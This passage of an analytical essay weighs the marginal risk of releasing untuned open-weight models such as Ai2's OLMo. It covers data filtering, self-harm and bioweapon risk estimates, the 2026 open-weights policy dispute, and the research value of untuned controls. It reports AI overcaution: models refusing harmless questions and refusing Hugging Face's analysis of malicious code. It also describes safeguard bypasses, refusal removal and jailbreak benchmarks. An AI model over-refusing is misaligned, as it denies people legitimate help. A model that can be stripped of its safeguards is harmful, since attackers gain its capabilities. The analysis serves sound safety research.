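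The filtered models also gave some confident false answers, which could harm an honest user who doesn't know about the gap in their medical knowledge. One suggested that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. Rathi and Radford reduced the problem by teaching the models to refuse medical questions. The model with the strictest word-by-word filtering learned this about twice as well as an unfiltered one, but the model trained with whole documents removed learned it badly and began refusing harmless questions on other subjects.

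Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, a model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens, while one with both needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. General ability hardly changed.

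Even with the 20-fold improvement, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training, and far below the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since Glarou and Jaggi measured how well small models predicted medical text, and O'Brien and colleagues measured how well larger ones answered questions. Still, the durability of filtering clearly depends a lot on how researchers measure it.

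*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the original result more directly. A model's weights can be written in many mathematically equivalent forms that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. The researchers briefly trained the models from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP's biology questions. In their original forms, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on its training questions and the filtered one reached 58.5%. When the researchers converted the filtered model to another form before training, it reached 69.3%. They could also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one.

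They suggest that filtering may provide little or no resistance to retraining once one allows for this. Their data support a slightly weaker conclusion. On questions that the models had not trained on, the unfiltered model scored 60.0% and the converted filtered model 54.0%. Part of the gap therefore remained, although with three runs of each model it could be noise. The experiments were also much shorter than those in *Deep Ignorance*, but they do show that the 10,000 steps are not a guarantee. Thinking Machines Lab likewise describes filtering as an active research question, not an established solution, and *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the findings carry over to biological models.

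Even if filtering is durable, it would barely affect a model's AILuminate grade, since biological weapons are only part of one of the benchmark's twelve categories. A filtered chatbot without safety tuning would probably try to answer questions about them and get the biology wrong, but an evaluator that does not check facts could still mark the answers as violations. A safety-tuned model with all the dangerous knowledge in its weights could easily get a better grade. That model would be safer for the student, but someone who wanted to build a weapon would also prefer it, because they could remove the refusals and use the knowledge.

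## How much risk does an untuned research model add?

A scammer who asks OLMo to write a phishing email does harm with OLMo. But if the scammer would otherwise have got an equally good email from Llama, Ai2's release added nothing to that harm. The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with it minus the expected harm without it:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

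Both terms include everything else people could use, such as other models, search engines and libraries. The result can be negative, for instance if a release helps defenders more than attackers or draws users away from a worse model.

Ai2 could have published OLMo with safety tuning, and comparing the actual release with that alternative shows how much risk the missing tuning adds. Comparing it with no release can give a very different answer. A model with dangerous knowledge might add a lot of risk compared with no release but hardly any compared with a tuned version, because attackers could remove the tuned version's refusals.

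### Six steps for estimating it

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, adapted a method from computer security to estimate the marginal risk of open-weight models. It has six steps, shown here for phishing:

1. Identify the threat. Who would write phishing emails with the model, how would they do it, and what resources do they have?
2. Describe the existing risk. How much phishing would there be without open models?
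3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Do open models make phishing more common or more effective, given those defences? A filter that blocks suspicious links works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the email.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk, for example with better filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

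Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to check seven earlier studies, each on a different threat, and found the analysis incomplete in six. Four studies, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, gave no evidence of marginal risk. The one on biological weapons also left out the existing risk, which matters because much of the information a model can give about dangerous pathogens is already online. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as they point out, but on its own it can't show that open models add risk.

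They also assessed two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for software that finds security holes automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it to be considerable for sexualized images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone or laptop. The developer of a closed model can block these requests, but the developer of an open one can't reliably do so.

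The method has limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, so it can't show whether a model should be released, and it covers only threats that someone has thought of. Some of the paper's co-authors work for organizations that publish or host open models, including EleutherAI, Meta and Hugging Face.

### A conversation about self-harm

The framework is meant for deliberate misuse, which doesn't include a person in distress talking to a chatbot. The same steps still work if "threat" means a way harm could happen.

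The threat here is that someone thinking about suicide confides in a chatbot built on OLMo, and the chatbot encourages suicide or answers a question about methods. The person needs no skill or money for this to happen, but they have to come across the model first. Few people in a crisis would install a research model on their own computer, so the most likely route is an app whose operator chose OLMo.

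The risk exists without OLMo, because people already discuss suicide with other chatbots and can find harmful material through a search engine. Existing defences include refusals and crisis-line messages in tuned models, filters in apps, and help from family and doctors. An app that runs OLMo as a bare model lacks the refusals, crisis-line messages and filters.

Some invented numbers show what the release might add. Suppose that an app has 1,000 such conversations a year and that OLMo responds harmfully in 40% of them. Without OLMo, the operator would have chosen one of the options below:

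| What the operator would otherwise have used | Harmful responses with it | Harmful responses with OLMo | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free model with safety tuning (2% harmful) | 20 | 400 | 380 |
| The same tuned model, where the operator would also have put a filter on OLMo that stops 95% of harmful responses | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| A model with its refusals removed (90% harmful) | 900 | 400 | −500 |

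In the first row, safety tuning that brought OLMo down to 2% would remove all the added risk. The model's general ability matters much less, because even a weak model can write fluent, sympathetic sentences that make a bad situation worse. A more capable model might be more persuasive, but causing this harm doesn't require hard-to-find knowledge.

An operator can defend against this risk fairly easily with a filter or some extra training, but the person using the app can't. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers and users of open models have not settled how to divide responsibility for safety. They recommend that developers state which precautions they have taken and which they leave to others. Ai2's model card does a better job of stating the precautions Ai2 has taken than those it leaves to others.

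The added risk is very uncertain because there is no public count of apps that run OLMo or of their conversations with users, and it is hard to know how often a bad answer changes what someone does. Thinking Machines Lab had an outside company, Handshake AI, test Inkling on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety before release. Such tests can show how a model answers, but not how often vulnerable people will use it. Few people seem to use OLMo, so the total added harm is probably small, but most of it would come from the missing safety tuning.

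### Help with a biological weapon

The threat here is a person or small group that wants to make and spread a dangerous pathogen. They might be novices or trained biologists, and they need materials, laboratory skills and time as well as information.

The existing risk includes whatever malicious users could already do with textbooks, scientific papers and other models. Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the relevant information compared with the internet alone. Those results are from early 2024, and models have become far more capable since then.

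The open-weight models that an attacker could use instead of OLMo have improved too. One is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in its comparison, and warned that anyone who hosts the model can get around its safeguards. In tests by the nonprofit SaferAI, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, and it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

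Most existing defences are outside the model. They include the difficulty of laboratory work, checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, and public health systems that detect and contain outbreaks. None of these depends on whether the attacker consulted OLMo or GLM-5.2.

OLMo probably adds almost no risk of biological misuse. This 7-billion-parameter model from July 2024 almost certainly gives worse help with biology than the best models an attacker can now download. An attacker with only a laptop might be unable to run GLM-5.2, but could choose a newer small model with its refusals removed. Adding refusals to OLMo would hardly reduce that risk, because an attacker has no reason to use the model.

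Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people a year try to make such a weapon and that each has a 3 in 100,000 chance of success with the tools already available. If OLMo leaves that chance unchanged, its release adds no risk, with or without safety tuning. If a much stronger model raises the chance to 5 in 100,000, it adds 20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004 successful attacks a year. If an attack would kill a million people, the stronger model adds 400 expected deaths a year, even though the increase in attacks is too small to observe directly.

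This kind of added risk would be hard to defend against. In a post published by Anthropic in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Checks on DNA orders could help sooner, but only if suppliers apply them widely.

The conclusion about OLMo depends on two assumptions: that its training data did not give it unusual knowledge of dangerous biology, and that further training would not make it better than the alternatives. A developer can test both assumptions before release, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. It is much harder to find out how many people would try to build a weapon or what stops them.

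Missing safety tuning matters much more in the self-harm case because a vulnerable person usually uses whichever chatbot an app provides. Each badly behaved app can therefore add harm, even if its model is weak and worse ones exist elsewhere. Attackers look for the most useful tool, so a new model adds risk there mainly if it is better for their purpose than anything else they can get.

### How the idea entered policy

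President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI told the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the report in July 2024. The NTIA assessed marginal risks and benefits and concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

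The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review by an international group of experts, also discusses marginal risk, but more cautiously. It describes the approach as complex in practice because the effects of a release depend on where and how people use the model. It says that developers should evaluate the risks before releasing open weights, and that the evaluation should account for attackers who fine-tune the model and remove its safeguards.

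The report says the benefits of releasing models "not capable enough to be dangerous" may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. OLMo seems to fit that description for biological weapons. It fits less well for self-harm, where a model needs very little capability to be dangerous.

Between the two reports, the gap between open and closed models narrowed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The NTIA's 2024 conclusion is therefore weak evidence about today's strongest open models, though it is still relevant to a small model from that year.

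### Objections to marginal risk

Each release raises the baseline for the next, so small additions can build up, as Wallace and colleagues warned in their study of gpt-oss. If each of 20 releases raised the risk of some attack by a hypothetical 5%, the final risk would be 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times the starting risk.

A developer can partly address this by also comparing its model's risk with the level at a fixed date, such as the start of 2024, or with an absolute limit on acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. These measures don't settle which developers should hold back, because the developer of the twentieth model can fairly point out that the other nineteen contributed just as much.

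For biological weapons, OLMo adds almost nothing to this build-up. The baseline is the most useful model an attacker can already get, and a hundred more models like OLMo would not raise it. Harm to vulnerable users, however, does add up across apps. If a hundred apps each produced the 380 additional harmful responses a year in the first row of the table, the total would be 38,000 a year. A developer that looked only at its own model would miss most of these.

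A second difficulty is that nobody can undo a release. Tse and colleagues point out that the developer of a closed model can still open it later. Waiting therefore keeps more options available. It also gives outside testers time to find dangers that the developer missed.

The value of waiting depends on what might change. A model can become more dangerous after release if someone gives it better tools. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Cambridge computer scientist Hanna Foerster says that much of the danger comes from the software around a model, which can let it run code and act on its own. But an attacker could connect the same software to a stronger model, so OLMo is unlikely to become an attacker's best choice later.

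Taking down a model also does some good, even though copies survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that removal from hosting platforms is a significant barrier for many casual malicious users. It would probably also be a barrier for app developers who just want a convenient free model, though not for apps that already have a copy. Surviving copies are therefore a bigger problem for biological weapons, where one determined person is enough, than for self-harm.

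A lack of evidence is also hard to interpret. The six incomplete studies that Kapoor and colleagues examined don't show whether the marginal risk was high or low. Developers can't see how people use downloaded weights, so harm can easily occur without anyone tracing it to a model.

The absence of reported harm is stronger evidence that a model has done no harm when the public would be more likely to hear about it. For example, if the probability that a model has caused serious harm starts at 50%, and the public would have had a 30% chance of learning of such harm (both numbers are invented), hearing nothing lowers the probability only to 0.35 / 0.85, or 41%. With a 95% chance of hearing, it would fall to about 5%.

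Better studies can partly replace waiting for incidents. A test of OLMo's knowledge of biology would be better evidence about the weapon threat than years without a known attack. For self-harm, researchers would need to find the apps that use untuned models and examine what happens in them. No such study seems to exist, so the judgment that the added harm is small relies mostly on OLMo's low download count.

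### The 2026 dispute over powerful open models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). Technology companies responded with an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

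The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which appeared on Microsoft's website on 24 July 2026, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that many outside researchers will find and fix more weaknesses than a few companies working in private. It asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and supports protections that respond to demonstrated harms.

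Waiting for demonstrated harm before responding could work for threats that cause many small, measurable losses, such as fraud. It is a poor rule for biological weapons, because the first demonstrated harm could be an epidemic.

More than 270 companies and organizations had signed the letter by the time Microsoft closed the list. Many would gain from wider use of open models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out the computers that run them, and many of the smaller signatories build products on them. EleutherAI also signed, but Ai2 is not listed. OpenAI signed too, although it earns most of its money from closed models.

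Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, says open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation (Combs, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open-weight AI models*). Nvidia sells the chips that most AI models run on, and Shepard (2026) pointed out in Fortune that open weights could increase AI use worldwide and therefore Nvidia's sales. Huang may still be right, but Nvidia would benefit whether or not open models made anyone safer.

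Anthropic did not sign. In his post a few days later, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and he spoke favourably of industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from universities and startups.

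Amodei disagrees with the letter mainly about defence. Its signatories expect broad access to help defenders, but he thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders, and his main worry is biology. He wants each model tested to settle the question.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because it sells access to closed models and loses customers to free alternatives. Amodei said that protecting American AI companies from competition had never been his goal. His other proposals, tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would also hold back some of Anthropic's strongest competitors.

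On 31 July, Thinking Machines Lab proposed a middle course in which a developer asks two questions before releasing weights. "Is the model safe?" covers what harmful tasks the model can do, including after someone removes its safeguards. "Is the ecosystem ready?" covers whether the rest of society can cope, for example whether organizations can patch their software before attackers find the vulnerabilities. If the answers are uncertain, the developer can start with monitored access and widen it in stages as evidence comes in.

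The second question is better than just comparing models, because the same model can be too dangerous one year and acceptable the next. It is also harder to answer, and Thinking Machines Lab gives no threshold for readiness. The company publishes open-weight models and sells a service for customizing them, so it has an interest in an approach that permits careful release.

Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights.

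Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 after its release. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model can find security holes and build complete attacks on them without human help. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. The researchers conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

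In those tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. That head start lasted about five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the comparison because GLM-5.3 is a free competitor to its own products, but CAISI, which sells no products, also assessed GLM-5.3's hacking abilities and rated it the most capable open-weight model in that area.

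By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, considers this a reason to doubt the case for a ban. Lambert's publication, Interconnects AI, signed the letter. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence, but a month is short and hackers rarely announce which model they used.

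Open weights have also helped a defender. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. Hall reports that it used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Refusals can therefore add risk as well as reduce it, and a comparison that counts only attackers would miss the added risk.

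The case also shows why Kapoor and colleagues asked people to state their assumptions. In 2024 they rated the marginal risk from automated hacking tools as low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that progress would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. GLM-5.3 puts both assumptions in doubt, so their conclusion no longer applies to the strongest open models.

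In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.ai published a risk framework by Tse and colleagues, who ask developers to consider a model's capability, the people who might misuse it, the settings in which it will run and society's ability to withstand harm. They argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw open weights.

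The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green-zone model if the risk stays broadly acceptable even after others modify it. They should stage or restrict the release of a yellow-zone model, and hold back a red-zone model until they have re-evaluated it. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of responsible staging, so Z.ai is in effect approving its own release. Fasano and colleagues found that the published model still had weak safeguards, which suggests that two weeks of testing did not solve the underlying problem.

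### What this means for models well below the frontier

Most of this dispute concerns models far more capable than OLMo. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the frontier, and they recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below it. Thinking Machines Lab judged even Inkling, which is far newer than OLMo, mainly by what it added to existing open models. The alarm over GLM-5.3 is about capability, so it is not a good reason to condemn Ai2's release, which has very little capability.

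The release of GLM-5.3 lowers OLMo's marginal risk in hacking, because attackers now have a much better free tool. It is slightly uncomfortable that a weak model can look harmless just because someone else released a dangerous one, but this is the right answer to the narrow question of how much risk OLMo adds.

The dispute is much less useful for judging the risk of self-harm. The letter and Amodei's post don't discuss it, and the November framework concentrates on large-scale dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats and mass manipulation. A model could easily fall into the green zone for all of these and still respond terribly to a teenager in distress. The number of people who use a model is a better guide to its self-harm risk than how far it is behind the frontier.

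A research label should not exempt a model permanently. The exemption Amodei favours depends on capability, and Ai2's newer models are much stronger than the one MLCommons graded. An untuned model close to the frontier would need the same tests for dangerous capabilities as a commercial model, even if a laboratory published it for scientific purposes.

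## What does science gain from fully open models, and does it need them untuned?

Even a small added risk needs a reason, and Ai2's reason for releasing OLMo without safety tuning is scientific. That reason assumes that researchers need fully open models and that they need models without safety tuning. The evidence for the first claim is strong. The second is only partly right, because researchers need untuned versions for comparison but the finished chatbot doesn't have to be untuned.

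### What researchers do with public data and checkpoints

Few research groups could train such models themselves. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the 32B Olmo 3 Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million to rent. Studying a published model costs far less, but only if the release includes what researchers need.

Researchers need a model's training data to trace its answers back to their source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches everything an OLMo model trained on for passages that match its answer word for word. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, that is 3.2 billion documents. Checking every phrase against every document would take too long, so all positions in the training text are first sorted alphabetically by the words that follow them. The longest match for a phrase is then next to the place where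 the phrase itself would go, as in a dictionary. The tool keeps the longest and rarest matches and shows the documents they come from, which takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer.

In one example, OLMo correctly solved a mathematics competition problem that included the calculation 10! / (4! × 6!) = 210. OLMoTrace found the same calculation in data from the later stages of training, so the model may have recalled that step instead of working it out. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't prove that the matching document caused the answer. OLMoTrace also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), a later test on code, found it ineffective on passages longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables.

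Checkpoints saved during training let researchers follow how a behaviour forms. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested those of Olmo 3 and Apertus on examples with reversed labels, such as a glowing review marked "negative". A model that learns from the examples gives reversed answers, while one that relies on memorized patterns gives the usual ones. Both families switched back and forth between the two during training. The 32B Olmo 3 did consistently better on the study's tests after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Apertus's scores on common benchmarks stayed stable throughout, so those scores alone would not have revealed the switching.

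*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) followed three skills through eleven checkpoints of OLMo 2. The models could copy a repeated label from the first checkpoint, and later learned to hold back when no label was repeated. The last skill to appear was finding the label that belonged to an item's class, which the 7B model could do by 630 billion tokens but the 1B model never learned. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters did no better than chance at any checkpoint, so it could not show the order in which the skills develop. Old, weak research models are therefore not enough for some questions, so the models most useful to science will also tend to be more capable of harm.

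Checkpoints are a good record of one training run, but they are a poor guide to what a smaller run would have produced. *EvoLM* (2025) found that checkpoints from partway through a long run did consistently worse than models trained from start to finish on the same amount of data. Checkpoints are also scarce. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) calls this a major challenge for research on pretraining and bases its main analysis on OLMo 2 because Ai2 publishes so many of its checkpoints.

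None of these studies depended on whether the finished chatbot had safety tuning.

### Ai2's case for open safety research

Ai2 published the blog post *Open research is the key to unlocking safer AI* on 8 August 2024, a few weeks after releasing the model that MLCommons graded. The post argues that people who can only send prompts to a closed model will never really understand what the model has learned or how its training data shapes its answers. Outside researchers report the jailbreaks they find, but companies don't document what they do with the reports, and their fixes tend to address one narrow behaviour at a time. Ai2 considers the problem too big for any single institute, so it shares its data, models and evaluation methods.

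The post gives no data showing that fixes to closed models work worse. The later use of the resources it describes is better evidence. Three of them, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, are public datasets for teaching models when not to comply, and Ettinger and colleagues later took the safety prompts for Olmo 3 from them. Anyone can look up which requests Olmo 3 learned to refuse, change the list and train again. This only modestly supports the idea that a whole community benefits, since Ai2 was reusing its own work.

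Ai2 argues for openness in the post, but never for leaving out safety tuning. It says safety has to be part of every step of training, and it lists exploring the addition of safety data to OLMo's later training among its research aims. The model card presents the lack of safety data as deliberate, but the post suggests that Ai2 also saw it as work still to be done.

### Why researchers need untuned versions

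To measure what safety training does, researchers have to compare a model that has it with one that doesn't:

effect = v(without) − v(with),

where v is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer and everything else about the two models is the same.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares a base model with standard pretraining to one whose pretraining included safety measures. Attacks succeeded 44% of the time against the standard model and 11% of the time against the other, so the measures seem to have prevented about three-quarters of the successful attacks. Without the standard model, nobody could tell whether the measures had lowered the success rate at all.

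It is hard to find tuned and untuned models that differ only in their safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents a method that uses a model's internal activity to check whether its safety training is intact, and tests it using untuned Llama models. The base version of Llama 3.2 3B complied with 88% of harmful requests and the Instruct version with 30%. But Meta also trained the Instruct version to follow instructions, and it has not published the data outsiders would need to separate the effect of that training from the effect of safety training.

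A cleaner comparison would use two chat models that differ only in their safety examples, and the graded OLMo could be one of them. Ai2 published the base model, the instruction data and the code, so a researcher can add safety examples, repeat the training and attribute any difference between the two models to those examples. MLCommons also relied on OLMo's lack of safety tuning when it used the model as a control for its benchmark.

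Ettinger and colleagues ran a small experiment of this type to test whether safety data makes a model less able. They trained one model on a basic set of reasoning examples and another on the same set plus up to 100,000 safety examples. The average score on nine tests of ability was 39.2 for the first model and 40.9 for the second. Most of the gain came from a test of chat quality, and both coding scores fell slightly. The second model also had more training data, so the result is only weak evidence that safety data does little to reduce ability.

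Companies can make such comparisons privately. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares two OpenAI models that differed only in their method of safety training. Outsiders can read the results but can't repeat the experiment without OpenAI's data. Both models had the same amount of safety training, so the experiment shows which method works better but doesn't measure how much safety training achieves.

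An untuned model is also a useful starting point for testing new methods. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tried its method on three ordinary chat models, which already refused almost everything. With standard DPO, the rate of harmful answers was at or near zero in five of nine comparisons, leaving almost no room for improvement. For the main experiments, the researchers used models whose refusals had been removed.

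Researchers can therefore make a substitute for an untuned model from a tuned one, though it may be imperfect. A model that never had safety tuning is a cleaner control, because a model that has lost its refusals may keep other effects of the tuning. The audio models described earlier, for example, could still detect harmful requests after they had stopped refusing them.

### Ai2's later models have both

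Ai2's later releases are the best evidence that science doesn't need an untuned chatbot. Ai2 added safety data to OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 and still published the base models and the stages in between.

Comparing these stages has already shown that safety scores can fall or rise during later training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) reports safety scores for OLMo 2 after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. At all four sizes, the score was highest after SFT and lowest at the end, with the 32B model falling from 93.8 to 85.9. By contrast, the safety score of the 32B Olmo 3 Think model rose from 68.8 to 83.6 when Ettinger and colleagues continued its reinforcement learning for about three times as many steps, although the training prompts had no safety category. Anyone can download both versions to investigate why.

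Researchers can also change one stage of training and repeat the rest. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two branches of an OLMo model. One finished its pretraining on safety text and the other on ordinary web text, and both then had identical SFT and DPO. The safety branch was slightly less capable, which the researchers could attribute to the last part of pretraining because all later training was the same.

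The two later families lack a useful control, a chat model with ordinary instruction tuning and no safety data, because their SFT data already contains safety examples. The RL-Zero models skip SFT altogether, so they are too different to serve as that control. The graded OLMo can serve as one, though it uses an older base model.

A researcher could make the missing version by deleting the safety examples and repeating SFT. For the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct, this stage used 3.4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

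6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (3.4 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

One H100 running at 40% of its top speed would need roughly 100 hours, or about $200 at the rental price that Ettinger and colleagues use. Test runs and later stages would add to this, but many university groups could afford it. Ai2 could therefore have given the July 2024 chatbot safety tuning with little loss to science, as long as it published everything needed to make the untuned version. Still, a ready-made control has the advantage that everyone compares their results with the same model.

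### How the tuned models score

Ettinger and colleagues report these safety averages, where higher is safer:

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 91.1 (7B) | 84.2 (32B) |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 87.6 (7B) | 89.5 (32B, version 3.1) |
| Qwen 3, reasoning switched off | 78.4 (8B) | 81.6 (32B) |
| Apertus Instruct, first version | 71.1 (8B) | 77.1 (70B) |

Six tests count equally towards the average:

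- HarmBench has 320 harmful requests.
- WildGuard-Test has 749 requests written to get past a model's safeguards.
- DoAnythingNow puts harmful requests inside a well-known jailbreak.
- TrustLLM-JailbreakTrigger uses 13 kinds of jailbreak.
- WildJailbreak-Test mixes disguised harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar.
- XSTest does the same with simpler wording.

Ai2 checked its models against these six tests during development, and some of Olmo's training data comes from the same projects as two of the tests, which may favour Olmo. But the four smaller models rank in the same order, from OLMo 2 at 89.4 to Apertus at 76.9, on StrongReject, a jailbreak test that Ai2 held out. A fully open model can evidently refuse harmful requests at least as well as an open-weight model with private data.

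These scores can't be reliably converted into AILuminate grades, because the result depends on the reference used. If Olmo 3 7B's score of 87.6 is read as a failure rate of 12.4%, its grade would be "Poor" with the invented 2% reference used earlier, but "Good" with the 15.4% reference implied by MLCommons's jailbreak results.

Neither grade would be meaningful, because the 12.4 combines successful jailbreaks with refusals of harmless questions, while AILuminate counts only violations. AILuminate also uses different prompts and a different evaluator, and it grades each model relative to others. Ai2's tests contain far more jailbreaks. Gemma 2 27B averaged only 74.4 on them, mainly because it resisted just 29.4% of the DoAnythingNow prompts, yet AILuminate rated the smaller Gemma 2 9B "Very Good".

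An overly cautious model can score well even on Ai2's average. K2-V2, the fully open model from LLM360, scored 88.5 while answering only 5.7% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak-Test. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct answered 98.8% of them. These requests make up half of one of the six tests, so the difference lowers K2-V2's average by only 93.1 / 12, or about 8 points, and it would not lower an AILuminate score at all.

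The averages also change with the test settings. OLMo 2 7B Instruct scores 93.3 in the paper by Walsh and colleagues, 91.1 in the Olmo 3 report, and 80.6 in the Ai2 figures quoted earlier.

### Gated access for researchers

A developer could release an untuned chat model only to researchers who apply and prove who they are. Approved researchers would still get the weights, so they could examine the model's internal activity and retrain it, which they can't do through a chat window. The developer would know who has the model and could tell them about a fault. The application requirement would also keep out most casual users, including the app operator in the self-harm example. The developer of the modified Olmo 3 checkpoints mentioned earlier already uses a request form.

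Restricting access does much less to stop determined people. An approved user can pass on the files, as happened in 2023 when Meta's first Llama model leaked soon after Meta offered it to selected researchers. Anyone refused access could also rebuild an untuned chat model from the public base model and data for a few hundred dollars. To prevent that, the developer would have to restrict the base model and data too, which would stop people without approval from doing the checkpoint studies or tracing answers to their sources.

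Who the gate excludes depends on what counts as proof that someone is a researcher. A university email address is easy to check, but independent researchers, journalists and people at small companies may not have one. A committee could judge each project, but someone would have to pay for the reviews and applicants would have to wait. The people with the least money probably depend most on free models, and they may also find it hardest to prove that they are researchers.

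Replication would also be harder, because only approved people could check a result. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studies nine models from three developers. If each developer independently approved 90% of applicants, only 0.9³, or 73%, of the people who wanted to repeat the study would get all nine models. A developer might also forbid researchers to publish their own modified versions, or stop granting access when its funding ran out. Depositing the models in an independent archive with fixed rules would help prevent that loss of access.

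In the first OLMo paper, in early 2024, Ai2 argued that a stricter licence would not remove the overall risk because comparable models were already available under very permissive licences. The same argument applies to gated access. It is fairly convincing for a weak 7B model but much less so for a model better than anything else an attacker could get. Gated access therefore makes more sense for an untuned chat model near the frontier than for the OLMo model that MLCommons graded.

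### What a bad grade might do to research groups

A "Poor" grade could plausibly make a funder or university administrator hesitate, especially one who doesn't know the model was a control, but this is conjecture.

The evidence on hosting is ambiguous. The first OLMo 7B Instruct no longer has a host on OpenRouter, but lack of demand is enough to explain that. The ungraded Olmo 3 7B base model had no host on Hugging Face either.

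Ai2 started safety tuning before MLCommons published the grade, so the grade probably didn't prompt it. Ai2 described adding safety data as a research aim in August 2024 and released OLMo 2 with some safety training in November, and the grade came out in December. The grade may have encouraged Ai2 to do more for Olmo 3, though Ai2 hasn't said so in anything it has published.

A bad grade might also make research groups less willing to be tested. Some providers have kept their results out of AILuminate's tables, but the known ones are companies. Ai2 let hackers test OLMo in public before the model received its grade, and it has kept publishing its own safety scores since, including those that fell during training.

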